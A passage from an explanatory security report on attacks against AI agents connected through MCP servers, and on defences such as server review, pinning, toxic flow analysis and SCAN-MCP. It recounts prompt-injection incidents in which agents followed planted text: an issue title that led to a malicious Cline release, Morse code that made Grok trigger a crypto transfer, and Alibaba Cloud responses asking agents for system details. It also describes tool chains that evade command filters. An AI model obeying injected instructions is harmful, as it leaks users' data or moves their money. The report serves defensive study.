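On 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program altered only to install the assistant OpenClaw on the user's machine. OSV (2026) classes the release as malicious but notes that OpenClaw itself is not. Cline's developers published a clean version about eight hours later, revoked the token, and changed their publishing method. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays a figure of about 4,000 downloads, but the number of machines may be lower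 than the headline states because one machine can download a package more than once.

The evidence that the attacker came in through the agent is good but circumstantial. Khan found failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February that matched tampering with the cache, and *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the entry to an issue with an injection in its title. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* still says that the attacker "reportedly" used this route. If the attacker did, the agent was needed only for the first step. An inspection of the agent's tools would have found an alarming combination of untrusted text and a command line, but not the path through the cache to the publishing tokens.

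Microsoft (2026) observed other attackers trying the same route, with injection attempts in public repositories that use AI workflows from several vendors. One attacker hid instructions in a type of comment that GitHub leaves out when it displays an issue but that the model still receives in the raw text.

**Grok and Bankrbot.** In May 2026, an attacker used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to send a command to Bankrbot, an AI system that carries out cryptocurrency transactions. Grok replies to posts on X, and Bankrbot's operator automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with Bankrbot, including Grok's. The attacker posted a message in Morse code that led Grok to produce a transfer command, and Bankrbot executed the command as if it came from the wallet's owner. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the transfer at 3 billion DRB tokens,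 worth $150,000 to $200,000.

CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* adds that the wallet held a digital membership pass that appears to have widened its transfer rights. The operator said that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet. Bankrbot was therefore a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, because it acted on a stranger's command that reached it from Grok's account. Most of the money came back, according to TodayOnChain's *How one trader used morse code to trick Grok*. The attack involved no private data, so a check for Willison's three conditions could have missed the danger.

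**Alibaba Cloud.** In the most recent case, in December 2026, a developer found that ordinary queries through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool returned instructions for AI agents instead of the expected answers. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the instructions asked for the computer's login name, its public network address, the address of the project's code repository, and the agent's task, instructions and permitted tools, none of which were related to the queries. This case does not fit the usual division between malicious servers and text from outsiders.

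The developer supplied none of the text, and there is no sign that any other agent did. Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the text to counter suspected automated abuse, and said it would stop using prompts for such measures. It blamed a high rate of requests, yet the developer could trigger the response with a single request that carried the tool's identifier. One other user could not reproduce the behaviour. Whatever the motive, the instructions came from the legitimate operator of a service, over a connection with a valid certificate, so a user who checked only whether the service was genuine would have trusted them.

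### The chains compared

The table lists the demonstrations first, then the incidents. Where the attacker's own code took over from the agent, the private-data and outbound-route columns describe what that code could reach.

| Case | Untrusted source | Private-data tool | Outbound tool | Approvals | Outcome and fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weather and bank, 2025 (demonstration) | Template from the malicious weather server | Monzo server | Weather server's added tool | Asked at every step; an author accepted | Real balance sent to a public address; no fix reported |
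| Jira and Cursor, 2025 (demonstration) | Jira ticket, possibly from a support email | Cursor's file access | Ticket comment or web request | None for the repository token; asked before sending the cloud credentials | Token leaked, dummy credentials found but not sent automatically; advice to users only |
| Slack previews, 2025 (demonstration) | Document or source file | Slack channel or local file | Slack server, through link previews | Usual by default, but easy to waive for a private channel | Message and key leaked; two-line fix that users must apply |
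| GitHub issue, 2025 (demonstration) | Public issue | GitHub server, private repositories | GitHub server, public pull request | Asked by default; "Always Allow" available | Private details published; no complete fix possible in the server |
| Calendar and Claude Desktop, 2026 (demonstration) | Calendar event | Any file the user can read | Code run through Desktop Commander | None, once the user has allowed the tools to run without prompts | Code ran; Anthropic declined to fix it |
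| Sentry errors, 2026 (demonstration at real companies) | Fake error report | Developer's files and keys | Installed software | None beyond the request to fix errors, according to Tenet | Test code ran at more than 100 companies; filter for one string |
| Cline, 2026 (incident) | Issue title, reportedly | Nightly release job, through the shared cache | Attacker's code in that job | None; the agent ran unattended | Unauthorised release; agent removed, token revoked after the release |
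| Grok and Bankrbot, 2026 (incident) | Post on X | None | Bankrbot, which moved money | None reported | $150,000 to $200,000 transferred, most reportedly returned |
| Alibaba Cloud, 2026 (incident) | Error responses from the provider | User's computer and the agent's instructions | Reply to an address in the text | None reached; the developer did not comply | No known leak; company says it will stop |

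## The case for reviewing each server, and what such review cannot see

The most familiar defence against unsafe software is to inspect it before anyone installs it. For MCP, this means reading a server's code and tool descriptions, confirming who published it, pinning the version users may run, and repeating the review when something changes. An organisation can use the results to list the servers its staff may connect.

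Some servers are malicious and many more are badly written. Either kind can expose data while the agent does exactly what the user asked, so the case for reviewing each server does not depend on planted text or on how models behave. Review may also be the only check. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found that 20.0% of the applications it examined had neither a list of permitted tools nor an approval step, so the model could call any tool a connected server offered.

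### An email server that copied its users' messages

In September 2025, the security company Koi found a server called postmark-mcp that was stealing email. The server let agents send messages through Postmark, an email delivery service. Postmark had published a genuine server of that name on GitHub, but not on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Someone else copied the code and published it there. Koi reports that the copy worked properly up to version 1.0.15. Version 1.0.16 added a line that blind-copied outgoing emails to the publisher's address.

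The agent made the right call with the right recipient, and no planted instructions were involved. The server added the extra address after it received the call, so a confirmation window would have shown nothing wrong. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) reproduces the code, which shows that the server sent the agent a success message naming only the intended recipient.

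A person reading the code could have caught the blind copy. Snyk compared version 1.0.15 with version 1.0.18 and found no other notable difference, so a reviewer checking the update would have had few other changes to read. Koi says its automated system flagged the change in behaviour.

Checking the author's name would not have helped. The copied code still credited Jabal Torres, who, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, works at Postmark and created the genuine project. Postmark said afterwards that it had nothing to do with the package. Such impersonation is the argument for signing, in which a publisher attaches a cryptographic signature that others can verify but an impostor cannot forge.

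Koi describes the server as trusted infrastructure and guesses that it diverted 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, assuming 1,500 downloads a week, a fifth of them in active use at separate organisations, and 10 to 50 emails a day from each. In Snyk's timeline, the first version appeared on 15 September, version 1.0.18 was out by 17 September, and the package was gone by 25 September, so users had only about two days to come to trust the clean versions. The Hacker News (2025) counts 1,643 downloads in total, some of which may have been clean versions. "Every email" is also slightly too strong, because in Snyk's copy of version 1.0.18 the line is in the ordinary sending tool but not in the one that sends from templates.

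Deleting the package from npm did not stop installed copies, which kept running until users removed them. A shared warning helps users find those copies. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database that automated scanners can search, marked the package as malicious on 26 September.

### An unauthenticated interface in a WhatsApp server

Honest developers write unsafe servers too. In July 2026, OSV published details of CVE-2026-46555, a flaw in a WhatsApp server, rated 7.7 out of 10 for severity. One part of the server, the bridge, runs on the user's computer, where it maintains the connection to WhatsApp and listens for requests. Before version 0.2.1, the bridge did not check who was making a request and would attach any file the user could read.

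Any program running under the user's account could therefore send WhatsApp messages as the user, or send out the user's private keys as an attachment. A web page could do the same through DNS rebinding, in which a site changes the IP address its domain name points to so that a visitor's browser sends requests to the visitor's own computer. The record also lists other MCP servers as possible callers, so a malicious server could have used the WhatsApp connection directly, without misleading the model.

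Version 0.2.1 fixed this. The bridge now requires a secret token with every request, checks the host name each request was meant for, and accepts attachments only from one folder. OSV's *CVE-2026-10264* (2026) records a related flaw in the send function of a different developer's WhatsApp server, along with a separate patch. Similar servers each need their own review because fixing one does not fix the others.

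The update has no bearing on Invariant Labs' single-message attack, which used only a WhatsApp server's normal functions.

Mistakes of this kind are common in published vulnerability records. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) started from 119 records that mentioned MCP and kept the 24 that concerned this protocol and met its standards of evidence. Of these, it rated 21 critical or high in severity and traced 18 at least partly to software that passed on input without checking it properly. Three of the critical ones were in Anthropic's server for the version-control program Git, which shows that even a well-known publisher's code needs to be read. The collection is small and includes only disclosed flaws, so it can't show how common such flaws are.

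### What two large scans found

Two studies from 2026 automated the review and ran it on thousands of servers. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) took a census of MCP's official registry, which listed 21,643 servers in August, and obtained source code for 14,353 of them. A scanner searched this code for 31 patterns in eight classes of weakness. Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand, and only 56% were real.

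The error rate varied so much between classes of weakness that Kraishan corrected the figure for each class separately. The most common serious weakness was being open to the network without authentication, which affected 9.6% of servers before correction and 6.8% after. Correction reduced the figure for command injection, in which a server runs commands built from unchecked input, from 1.06% to 0.18%. About 7.6% of the servers had a high-severity weakness after correction.

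The scanner detected no tool poisoning in the 14,353 servers. Kraishan calculates from this that the true rate of openly worded poisoning is at most 0.027%. That limit is probably too low, because the scanner looked for poisoning in tool definitions and could extract these from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories. For zero cases in 4,238 repositories, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 0.09%. Even so, poisoning of the kind seen in published demonstrations is evidently rare in the registry.

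Kraishan acknowledges that the scanner could have missed disguised instructions. The scanner also checked code from GitHub, whereas users of postmark-mcp received altered code from npm. None of its eight classes covers a server that copies data to an address written into its code. It also could not detect text from outsiders, such as the planted issue at the software firm, because that text was never in any of the code.

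The census also measured how servers change. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, Kraishan compared each version's registry entry with the next.

| Change between versions | Share of the 8,900 servers |
| --- | --- |
| Any change to description, packages or remote address | 51.1% |
| Silent change: same identifiers, different meaning or destination | 40.6% |
| Description rewritten | 36.4% |
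| Remote address moved to a different host | 4.2% (370 servers) |

The 40.6% is less alarming than it sounds because it counts rewritten descriptions as silent changes, and "description" here means the text of the server's registry listing. The registry does not store tool descriptions, so the census cannot show how often the text that reaches the model changed. The 370 moved addresses matter more, because an installed host may start sending its requests to a different machine without notice. Kraishan expects most were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor the host can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

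Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. Many people install a server long after its first day, when its developer may have stopped revising the listing, so Kraishan overstates this result in concluding that a typical review at installation describes a server that had already changed the same day. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a high-severity weakness, which is more useful for reviewers to know. Kraishan suggests that careless maintenance explains both. Popularity is a much weaker guide, as a project's number of GitHub stars was almost unrelated to its number of findings.

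Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Unsafe by Flow*, searched for fewer kinds of flaw in greater depth. Their program, MCP-BiFlow, uses taint analysis, which marks data that an outsider may control and follows it through the code. The program traces data from the arguments of a tool call to a dangerous operation, such as running a command, and from outside content to the text that a tool returns. It detected 30 of 32 known vulnerabilities, while the best of four other scanners detected 11.

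Hou and colleagues then ran MCP-BiFlow on 15,452 repositories. It flagged 549 groups of suspicious paths in 424 servers, and manual review confirmed 118 unsafe paths in 87 servers. Of those 118 paths, 111 let an attacker get the server to execute code. One was in a text editor whose viewing tool checked only that a folder's name was a complete file path before placing it inside a system command. A name containing further commands would pass that check.

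The 87 servers are about 0.6% of the repositories. This is a minimum, because the reviewers looked at the highest-risk results and kept only those that met a strict standard for disclosure. Hou and colleagues also assume an honest server and analyse each server's code by itself, so the trace ends when a tool returns a web page or an issue to the agent. If the model then copies part of that text into a call to another server, the connection does not appear in either server's code.

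### Keeping a review valid after installation

A review covers only the version that the reviewer examined. *MCP-38* lists several ways a server can become unsafe afterwards, including new code behind an unchanged tool interface, a redirected address and a compromised component. Pinning means recording what the user approved and rejecting or reporting anything else. Different kinds of pinning address different items on that list.

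A host can pin tool descriptions by storing their hashes. Four days after its WhatsApp demonstration, Invariant Labs released a scanner that does this (*Introducing MCP-Scan*, 2025). *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) argues that every host should pin descriptions and ask the user for approval again when one changes, as a phone does when an updated app wants more access.

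Pinning the package goes further because it locks the code itself. Kraishan recommends that hosts record the package's hash and the server's remote address on first use and report any later change to either. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) surveys related proposals for authenticated tool definitions, including ETDI, and for servers that can attest to what they are.

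These checks would have had different effects on the cases so far.

| Case | Alert on changed descriptions | Fixed package version | Code review of each version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fact tool in the WhatsApp attack | Flags the change | No effect if one version contains both texts | Finds the second text, if the code is available |
| postmark-mcp | No alert, because the descriptions stayed the same | Protects users who stay on 1.0.15 or earlier | Finds the added line |
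| CVE-2026-46555 | No alert | Keeps the flaw in place | Can find the missing authentication |
| Planted issue at the software firm | No alert | No effect | Finds nothing wrong in the servers |

Keeping a server at a fixed version blocks good updates as well as bad ones. A user who refused updates was safe from postmark-mcp but stayed exposed to the WhatsApp flaw. The sensible policy is to keep each version until someone has reviewed the next one, and then update promptly. This takes a lot of reviewing, since the 8,900 servers in Kraishan's comparison averaged about four updates each within a year, although a few very active publishers raise the average.

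Remote servers are even harder to review because the user has no package to pin, and the operator can replace the code at any time without changing the address or tool descriptions. A signature or contract can establish who is responsible for the server, but an outside reviewer cannot confirm what code it is running.

### Eight sets of tools, one of them unsafe

Suppose a reviewer at the software firm examines the servers for the issue tracker, the file store and send-only email. The code is sound, the publishers are genuine, and nothing changes after approval. The planted issue can still lead the agent to send out a client's contract.

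Each server meets one of Willison's three conditions: the tracker brings in untrusted text, the file store holds private data, and the email tool can send data out. Each can be connected or not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sets of connected servers.

| Connected servers | Conditions still missing |
| --- | --- |
| None | All three |
| Tracker | Private data, way out |
| File store | Untrusted text, way out |
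| Email | Untrusted text, private data |
| Tracker and file store | Way out |
| Tracker and email | Private data |
| File store and email | Untrusted text |
| Tracker, file store and email | None |

Seven of the eight sets do not meet all three conditions. A reviewer who tests each server alone examines three of those seven and passes them all. A reviewer who also tests every pair examines another three and passes those too. Only a test of the full set, which meets all three conditions, reveals the problem.

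A set of servers meets every condition that any of its members meets, so knowing that no single server meets all three doesn't tell a reviewer whether the set does. The same email server is acceptable for a colleague who has connected only the tracker but completes the unsafe set for someone who also has the file store, so a single verdict on the email server cannot be right for both people. The server that completes the set is whichever one the user installs last. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) describes the resulting attacks as ones in which every tool is legitimate and the harm comes from combining them. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that harmless-looking tools can form exploitable chains even within one server.

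Server-by-server review could guarantee safety from this kind of theft only by refusing every server that meets a chosen one of the three conditions. For example, if nobody may connect a tool that sends data out, and the host has no such tool of its own, no combination of tools can meet all three. But the firm's agent could then no longer confirm a fault report by email, the task it was set up to do.

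The example is simpler than real installations. A full mailbox server or GitHub's server meets all three conditions by itself, so a reviewer who knows the test can catch it by reviewing that server alone. The host's own abilities also count toward the conditions, as Cursor's file access did in Zenity's attack through a Jira ticket. The other seven sets can also cause harm. With only the tracker and email, an outsider's issue could still lead the agent to send misleading messages from the firm's address.

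### Recording what each server can do

Defenders of reviewing each server can accept the counting argument and still reply that it depends on such review. Filling in the table of eight sets required knowing that the tracker carries outsiders' text and that the email tool can reach any address, and someone has to examine the servers one at a time to learn this. On this view, a review's most useful product is a description of what the server can do, and it is a mistake to reduce the review to "approved" or "rejected".

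In *MCP Pitfall Lab*, Hao and Tan (2026) propose a format for such descriptions. It extends the software bill of materials, an inventory of a program's components that companies already use to track known flaws. For each tool, the extended record states whether it is a source of protected data, an outbound tool or both, which arguments are risky (a free-form recipient, for example), and what checks the server applies. A firm can compare the records before and after an update and investigate any differences.

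Hao and Tan tested the format on small servers for email, documents and cryptocurrency, each in a careless and a hardened version. Twelve of the 24 checks concerned a real weakness. An ordinary inventory of components revealed none of these, while the extended record revealed all twelve. The extended record also produced nine false alarms, so a person would still have to go through the results.

Hardening removed every problem that Hao and Tan's code checker could detect, but this did not guarantee safer behaviour. In tests, the attacks' success rate then fell for email and cryptocurrency but rose for documents, from 8.3% to 25%. The tests had few runs, so the rise may be chance, and they used an older model, GPT-4.1-mini. Hao and Tan say that a record of sources and outbound tools shows only a possible path for data. They needed a log of the actual calls to establish that data had moved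 along it.

Some facts that a record needs are not in the server, such as a company's link between Jira and its support inbox, or the way Slack fetches link previews. A reviewer can record what a server can read and send, but the people who run it have to add who can write to the data it reads and where its messages go after it sends them.

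## The case for analysing all connected tools together

A record of what one server can read and send becomes useful when someone compares it with the records of the other servers connected to the same agent. In July 2025, Invariant Labs (2025) proposed automating this comparison with a method called toxic flow analysis. Snyk, which had announced a month earlier that it was buying the company, promoted the method the same day in Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025). The software examines everything connected to one agent and warns the user if an outsider's text could lead the agent to send out private data. It works out what the agent could do if it obeyed planted instructions, without trying to predict whether the model would obey them.

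The argument for this approach follows from the software firm's eight possible sets of servers, of which only the full set was unsafe.

### From a list of tools to a list of flows

The analysis runs in six steps.

1. List the tools. The scanner reads the host's configuration, finds the connected servers and asks each one for its tools. A complete list also includes the host's built-in abilities, such as the file access that Cursor's agent used in Zenity's Jira attack.
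2. Label each tool. Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* defines three labels for data theft, which correspond to untrusted sources, private-data tools and outbound tools. A tool can have several labels or none.
3. Draw a graph. Each tool is a point, and an arrow from one tool to another means that the agent could use the output of the first when it calls the second.
4. Search the graph for paths that include all three labels and end at an outbound tool.
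5. Score each path by the harm it could do.
6. Report the paths, with the worst first.

Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* suggests basing the score on how sensitive the data is, how easy the attack would be, how much the agent can access and where the data would go, but it gives no formula.

When there is only one agent, its model can copy any text in its context into the arguments of any tool, so the graph has an arrow from every tool to every other. A toxic flow therefore exists whenever the agent has at least one tool with each of the three labels, and the search only has to check whether each label is present. The graph is more useful when some arrows are missing, for example because two agents at the same company have different tools or because an outbound tool accepts only a number.

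Invariant Labs describes an attack in which the agent reads planted instructions, fetches private data and then sends it out. The private data can also be in the context before the instructions arrive, so a scanner has to allow for both orders, as long as the outbound call comes last.

The *Issue Code Reference* also defines a destructive toxic flow, which needs only an untrusted source and a tool that can do irreversible damage, such as deleting a file or sending money. The Bankrbot theft fits this definition, but a scan would have flagged it only if someone had labelled commands from Grok's account as untrusted.

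### Where the labels come from

Once the tools have labels, the rest of the analysis is mechanical, so most of its errors come from the labels. Zha and colleagues point out that tool descriptions, the obvious source for these labels, are optional and often leave out behaviour that matters for security.

MCP also lets servers label their tools with annotations, which are optional and have a fixed format. Four annotations describe how the tool behaves, and Model Context Protocol gives the default a host should assume for each one the server leaves out.

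| Annotation | Question it answers | Assumed answer if missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
| destructiveHint | Could its changes destroy something? | Yes |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with outside people or systems? | Yes |

These annotations are a poor match for the labels the analysis needs. None of them marks private data. The same open-world hint applies to a web search, which brings in strangers' text, and to an email tool, which carries data out. A tool that fetches web pages can be accurately labelled read-only, so a host may run it without asking for approval, even though the address it requests can carry stolen data to an attacker's site.

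Many servers have no annotations. A scanner that followed the cautious defaults would assume that every unannotated tool might contact the outside world, so it would flag almost any agent that can read private data. If it ignored unannotated tools, it would miss real data flows.

A server's annotations can also be deliberately false. When MCP's developers first discussed annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". They decided to call every annotation a hint and to require hosts to treat hints from untrusted servers as untrusted. A scanner can still use an unknown server's hint that a tool contacts outside parties, because a false one causes at worst a false alarm. Relying on an unknown server's hint that a tool is harmless is dangerous, because the scanner could miss a leak.

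Tool annotations may improve. In March 2026, the maintainers of Model Context Protocol counted five open proposals, including one from GitHub and OpenAI for labels of trust and sensitivity. The charter of the protocol's interest group on annotations lists six. A reader of Willison's newsletter had suggested recording whether a tool reads private data, handles untrusted content or can send data out, the same three labels that toxic flow analysis uses. As of March, however, no host showed users the existing annotations when asking for approval.

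Snyk uses AI classifiers to label tools as destructive, sensitive or public. A classifier can recognise that a messaging tool can send data out, even if the tool's maker never annotated it. But Snyk's scanner sends the classifiers little beyond configurations, names and descriptions, so they depend mainly on text from the server's maker. Zha and colleagues instead used a model to label tools from the tools' code. They checked its labels by hand and found that 96% were right, but that figure leaves out labels the model failed to assign.

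Logs of real calls can correct the labels later, and Invariant Labs designed the method to use them. In one test by Hao and Tan, the agent read an attacker's address from an image and used it as the destination in a later call. The log made it possible to link the two events, which a static record of the tools would not have done. But there are no logs for a tool the agent has never used, and a user choosing what to install wants an answer before the first call.

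Cases from earlier sections show how reasonable labels can be wrong, and a restricted email tool shows the opposite mistake.

| Tool | Reasonable label | What the label overlooks | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jira ticket reader | Internal and trusted | The company copies support emails into tickets | Missed flow |
| Slack posting, limited to a private channel | Not outbound | Slack fetches links to build previews | Missed flow |
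| Web page reader | Untrusted source only | The requested address can carry data | Missed flow |
| Email tool that can reach only staff | Outbound | The server rejects outside addresses | False alarm |

The Jira label depends on how each company has set up its support inbox, so a general classifier could not get it right for everyone, however much it was improved.

### Sixty flows from twelve tools

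Suppose an agent has twelve tools, each with exactly one label: four untrusted sources, five private-data tools and three outbound tools. Any combination of one tool from each group is a possible toxic flow, so there are 4 × 5 × 3 = 60. Adding a fourth outbound tool would raise the count to 80.

| Change | Flows afterwards | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove one untrusted source | 3 × 5 × 3 = 45 | 15 fewer |
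| Remove one private-data tool | 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 | 12 fewer |
| Remove one outbound tool | 4 × 5 × 2 = 40 | 20 fewer |
| Remove all three outbound tools | 4 × 5 × 0 = 0 | 60 fewer |
| Add one outbound tool | 4 × 5 × 4 = 80 | 20 more |

Removing a single tool eliminates the most flows when it comes from the smallest group, which here is the outbound tools. But the number of flows does not measure the risk, because an attacker needs only one. Disconnecting an untrusted source stops attackers who can write only to that source, but not those who can write to any of the other three.

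Label errors multiply in the same way. If the scanner fails to recognise one outbound tool, it misses 20 flows. If it recognises none of the three, it reports no flows for an agent that has 60. Wrongly labelling a calculator as outbound adds 20 false alarms.

Some tools have more than one label. A tool with two labels can form a flow with one other tool that has the third, and a tool with all three forms a flow by itself. A scanner that looked only for combinations of three different tools would miss both cases.

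### Whether anyone needs to check every subset

Invariant Labs wrote that securing an agent means considering "all possible combinations of tools", or the power set. Each added tool doubles the number of combinations, so 12 tools have 4,096, counting the empty set, and 30 tools have more than a billion.

One check of all the connected tools together is enough to find out whether any subset of them contains a toxic flow. Connecting another tool can create a path but cannot remove one, so a toxic flow in any subset also exists in the full set. Invariant Labs' procedure builds one graph and searches it for paths, so it doesn't require listing the subsets either.

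This holds for what an agent could do, but not necessarily for what a model will do, because an extra tool may distract the model from the attack or give it a more convenient way to comply. An agent that passes live attack tests with all tools connected may still fail with fewer, so Invariant Labs' remark is closer to the truth for that kind of testing.

Subsets also matter when the scan finds a flow and the user has to choose what to disconnect. In the example, a subset contains a flow if it has at least one tool from each group. There are (2⁴ − 1) × (2⁵ − 1) × (2³ − 1) = 15 × 31 × 7 = 3,255 such subsets, which leaves 841 without a flow. The user doesn't need to compare all 841, because each of them fits inside one of three larger safe sets:

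- nine tools, with nothing outbound;
- eight tools, with no untrusted source;
- seven tools, with no private data.

The nine-tool set keeps the most tools but may be the least useful. An agent that answers customers needs an outbound tool, while one that summarises reports for a single reader may manage without one. Someone who knows the agent's work therefore has to choose among the options the analysis lists.

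### What Agent Scan reports

Snyk's free scanner, Agent Scan, succeeds Invariant Labs' MCP-Scan, which gained a preview of toxic flow analysis in July 2025. Agent Scan searches the user's computer for the configuration files of hosts such as Claude Desktop and Cursor, connects to the servers listed in them, and collects the tool descriptions.

Scanning carries its own risk because a local server can describe its tools only while it is running, so the scanner has to start it by executing the command in the configuration file. Agent Scan asks for consent first, and Snyk recommends running the scanner in a sandbox if the servers are untrusted.

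Older versions of Snyk Agent Scan report problems by code. The *Issue Code Reference* has one code for toxic flows that leak data and another for destructive ones. Gearscope's *Snyk Agent Scan* (2026), a May 2026 review of version 0.5.4, listed toxic flows under six codes, but the reviewer had no Snyk account and could not run the analysis. A separate code flags any tool description that mentions a tool from another server. That warning should cover the rewritten fact tool in the WhatsApp attack.

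A copy of the scanner's documentation in TypingMind's *Snyk Agent Scan* says that versions 0.5.x, which Snyk plans to retire, look for toxic flows. It says that version 0.6 and later instead report scored indicators for threats such as prompt injection, exposure to untrusted or private data, and destructive capabilities. Its examples do not include toxic flows. Snyk warns that the output is experimental and may change without notice.

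Snyk's *Agent Supply Chain Security* describes how Evo, the company's platform for businesses, rates each server from 0 to 1,000 on five indexes: manipulative wording, prompt injection in a tool, untrusted content, private data and destructive capabilities. By default, a score of 600 or more raises an issue. None of the indexes covers outbound tools or paths from one server to another.

At the software firm, such a report would probably score the tracker high for untrusted content and the file store high for private data. The send-only email server might get no high score, because the examples of destructive capabilities are changing shared infrastructure, running system commands and moving money. The firm could see the same two warnings before and after it connected email, even though connecting email made the theft possible. The scores supply two of the labels that toxic flow analysis needs,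 but somebody still has to identify the outbound tools and put the three together.

Some local servers also have no score, because Evo assesses them by looking them up in Snyk's catalogue, which does not yet cover all of them. Evo marks the rest as discovered but not assessed. If one of these is the only outbound tool, a reader cannot tell from the other scores that the agent has one.

Toxic flows are still part of Snyk's plans. In its description of a related product, Evo Agent Guard, Snyk says that an agent with toxic flows cannot run until someone resolves them. Outside interest has also grown. *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025), an entry in the consultancy Thoughtworks' regular guide to new technology, put the method in the "Assess" category and called it early-stage. In April 2026, Thoughtworks kept it in that category but described it as a primary technique and recommended Agent Scan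 by name. Teams that follow this advice today should check which version of Agent Scan they are running, and whether its report combines the servers or only scores them one by one.

### SCAN-MCP's search within single servers

Zha and colleagues tested on a large scale whether software can find dangerous combinations of tools. Their system, SCAN-MCP, reads the source code of MCP servers and looks for chains of tools that an attacker could exploit.

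One of its cases involves a chain of two tools on the same server, one that runs commands and another that writes files. The command tool rejects dangerous instructions, such as the one that deletes files, but it checks only the command it receives. An attacker can use the file-writing tool to put the forbidden instruction in a script, then ask the command tool to run the script. Ordinary program analysis follows calls from one function to the next, so it misses this connection because neither tool's code refers to the other.

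SCAN-MCP works in three stages. The first matches each tool's name to the code that runs when an agent calls the tool, then extracts that code. A language model proposes the match, and the software accepts it only if it passes a check against the source code. No proposed match passed for 9,654 of the 90,200 tools in the study (10.7%), so the analysis excluded them.

Next, the model labels what each tool takes in and what it can do, using a fixed set of types such as "file read" or "command execution". It then considers the tools of a server in ordered pairs and answers two questions about each pair. Could the output or side effect of tool A feed into tool B? Could A create a condition that B needs in order to run? Conventional code applies six rules, which the paper calls gates, to the resulting graph:

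1. A connection counts only if the model answered yes to at least one question.
2. The chain must start at a tool that takes in untrusted input.
3. It must end at a tool that can affect the server or reach the network.
4. It must follow connections in the graph without visiting any tool twice.
5. At least one connection must carry data.
6. The chain may have at most three connections, and therefore four tools.

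The limit on chain length keeps the search manageable. A server with 22 tools has 22 × 21 = 462 ordered pairs. If every pair were connected, there would be 185,262 possible chains of two to four tools, and the number would grow steeply with each extra step. The limit also prevents SCAN-MCP from finding attacks that need more than four tools.

In the last stage, the model writes out an attack for each remaining candidate and predicts a visible effect, such as a new file or an outgoing request. The paper counts the result as a reported finding, and as a confirmed finding only if a person reproduces the predicted effect in an isolated virtual machine.

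Zha and colleagues ran the system on 10,121 servers collected between April and July 2025. It produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 (31%) described a chain of tools. Almost half of the chain reports concerned broken access control, such as reading files that should be off limits. To check the reports' accuracy, the researchers tested all 150 reports for a random sample of 100 servers, balanced by marketplace and programming language. They confirmed 105 of the 130 reports about single tools and 19 of the 20 about chains.

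As a control, the researchers also tried to reproduce the effect of each of the 19 confirmed chains using only its last tool. Each attempt started from the same clean state as the chain, and none succeeded, including those with repeated or specially encoded inputs. A reviewer who tested only the last tool in these ways would have missed the problem.

The sample of 20 chain reports, 19 of which were confirmed, is too small and unrepresentative to show that about 8,000 of all 8,422 reports are real. A standard 95% confidence interval for the share that are real runs from about 75% to nearly 100%. Even that range assumes the reports are independent, but the 19 confirmed chains came from just nine servers. Servers with 50 or more tools produced 31% of all chain reports but none of the 20 in the sample. Many reports also overlap, and grouping similar ones reduces the 8,422 to 6,848.

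The researchers also switched off parts of the system to see what each contributed. The table gives confirmed findings out of reported ones for the same 100 servers.

| Configuration | Chains | Single tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full SCAN-MCP | 19 of 20 | 105 of 130 |
| Without evidence and pattern filters | 27 of 96 | 141 of 423 |
| Without extracting each tool's code | 0 of 0 | 46 of 215 |
| Without comparing tools | 0 of 0 | 105 of 130 |
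| Language model alone, reading the whole repository | 6 of 8 | 58 of 118 |

The filters removed 68 chain reports that the researchers could not confirm and eight that were real. The full system therefore found at most 70% of the exploitable chains in the sample, and probably less, since the versions with and without filters may both have missed others. Filtering makes sense for a team that must test every report by hand, but a team about to connect an agent to its client files might prefer the longer list. Three other scanners, two of which use language models, reported no chains because the researchers ran them in modes that analyse one tool at a time.

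SCAN-MCP studies combinations of tools within one server, so it does not cover chains that cross between servers, such as the planted issue at the software firm. Zha and colleagues leave these to future work because servers can share data through files, web requests, prompts or credentials, which makes large studies hard to run and repeat. Cost is a smaller obstacle. The model's verdict on a pair of tools cost about $0.0004, so checking all 870 ordered pairs among 30 tools would cost around 36 cents. A more basic problem is that a collection of public servers does not show which ones people connect to the same agent.

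Unlike the attacks in earlier sections, these assume an attacker who can call the server's tools. Zha and colleagues made the calls themselves in the confirmation tests, so no model had to act on planted text. A chain also need not involve private data, as the script example shows. Another of their cases is closer to a toxic flow. Using a server that controls a web browser, the agent opens the attacker's page, clicks its button for choosing a file, and uploads a private file from the user's computer. A browser tool should be able to do each of these things. The server's developers at first considered the report out of scope, but about two weeks later they changed how the upload tool handles file locations.

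### When the analysis flags almost everything

The software firm's set-up has a toxic flow, and so does an agent connected only to a full mailbox server. Most agents that do useful work for a company would trigger the same warning, because they read something from outside, look something up and send something back. People learn to ignore a warning that appears for every agent. An analysis of the tools alone also can't distinguish an ordinary fault report from a planted one, because both use the same tools in the same order.

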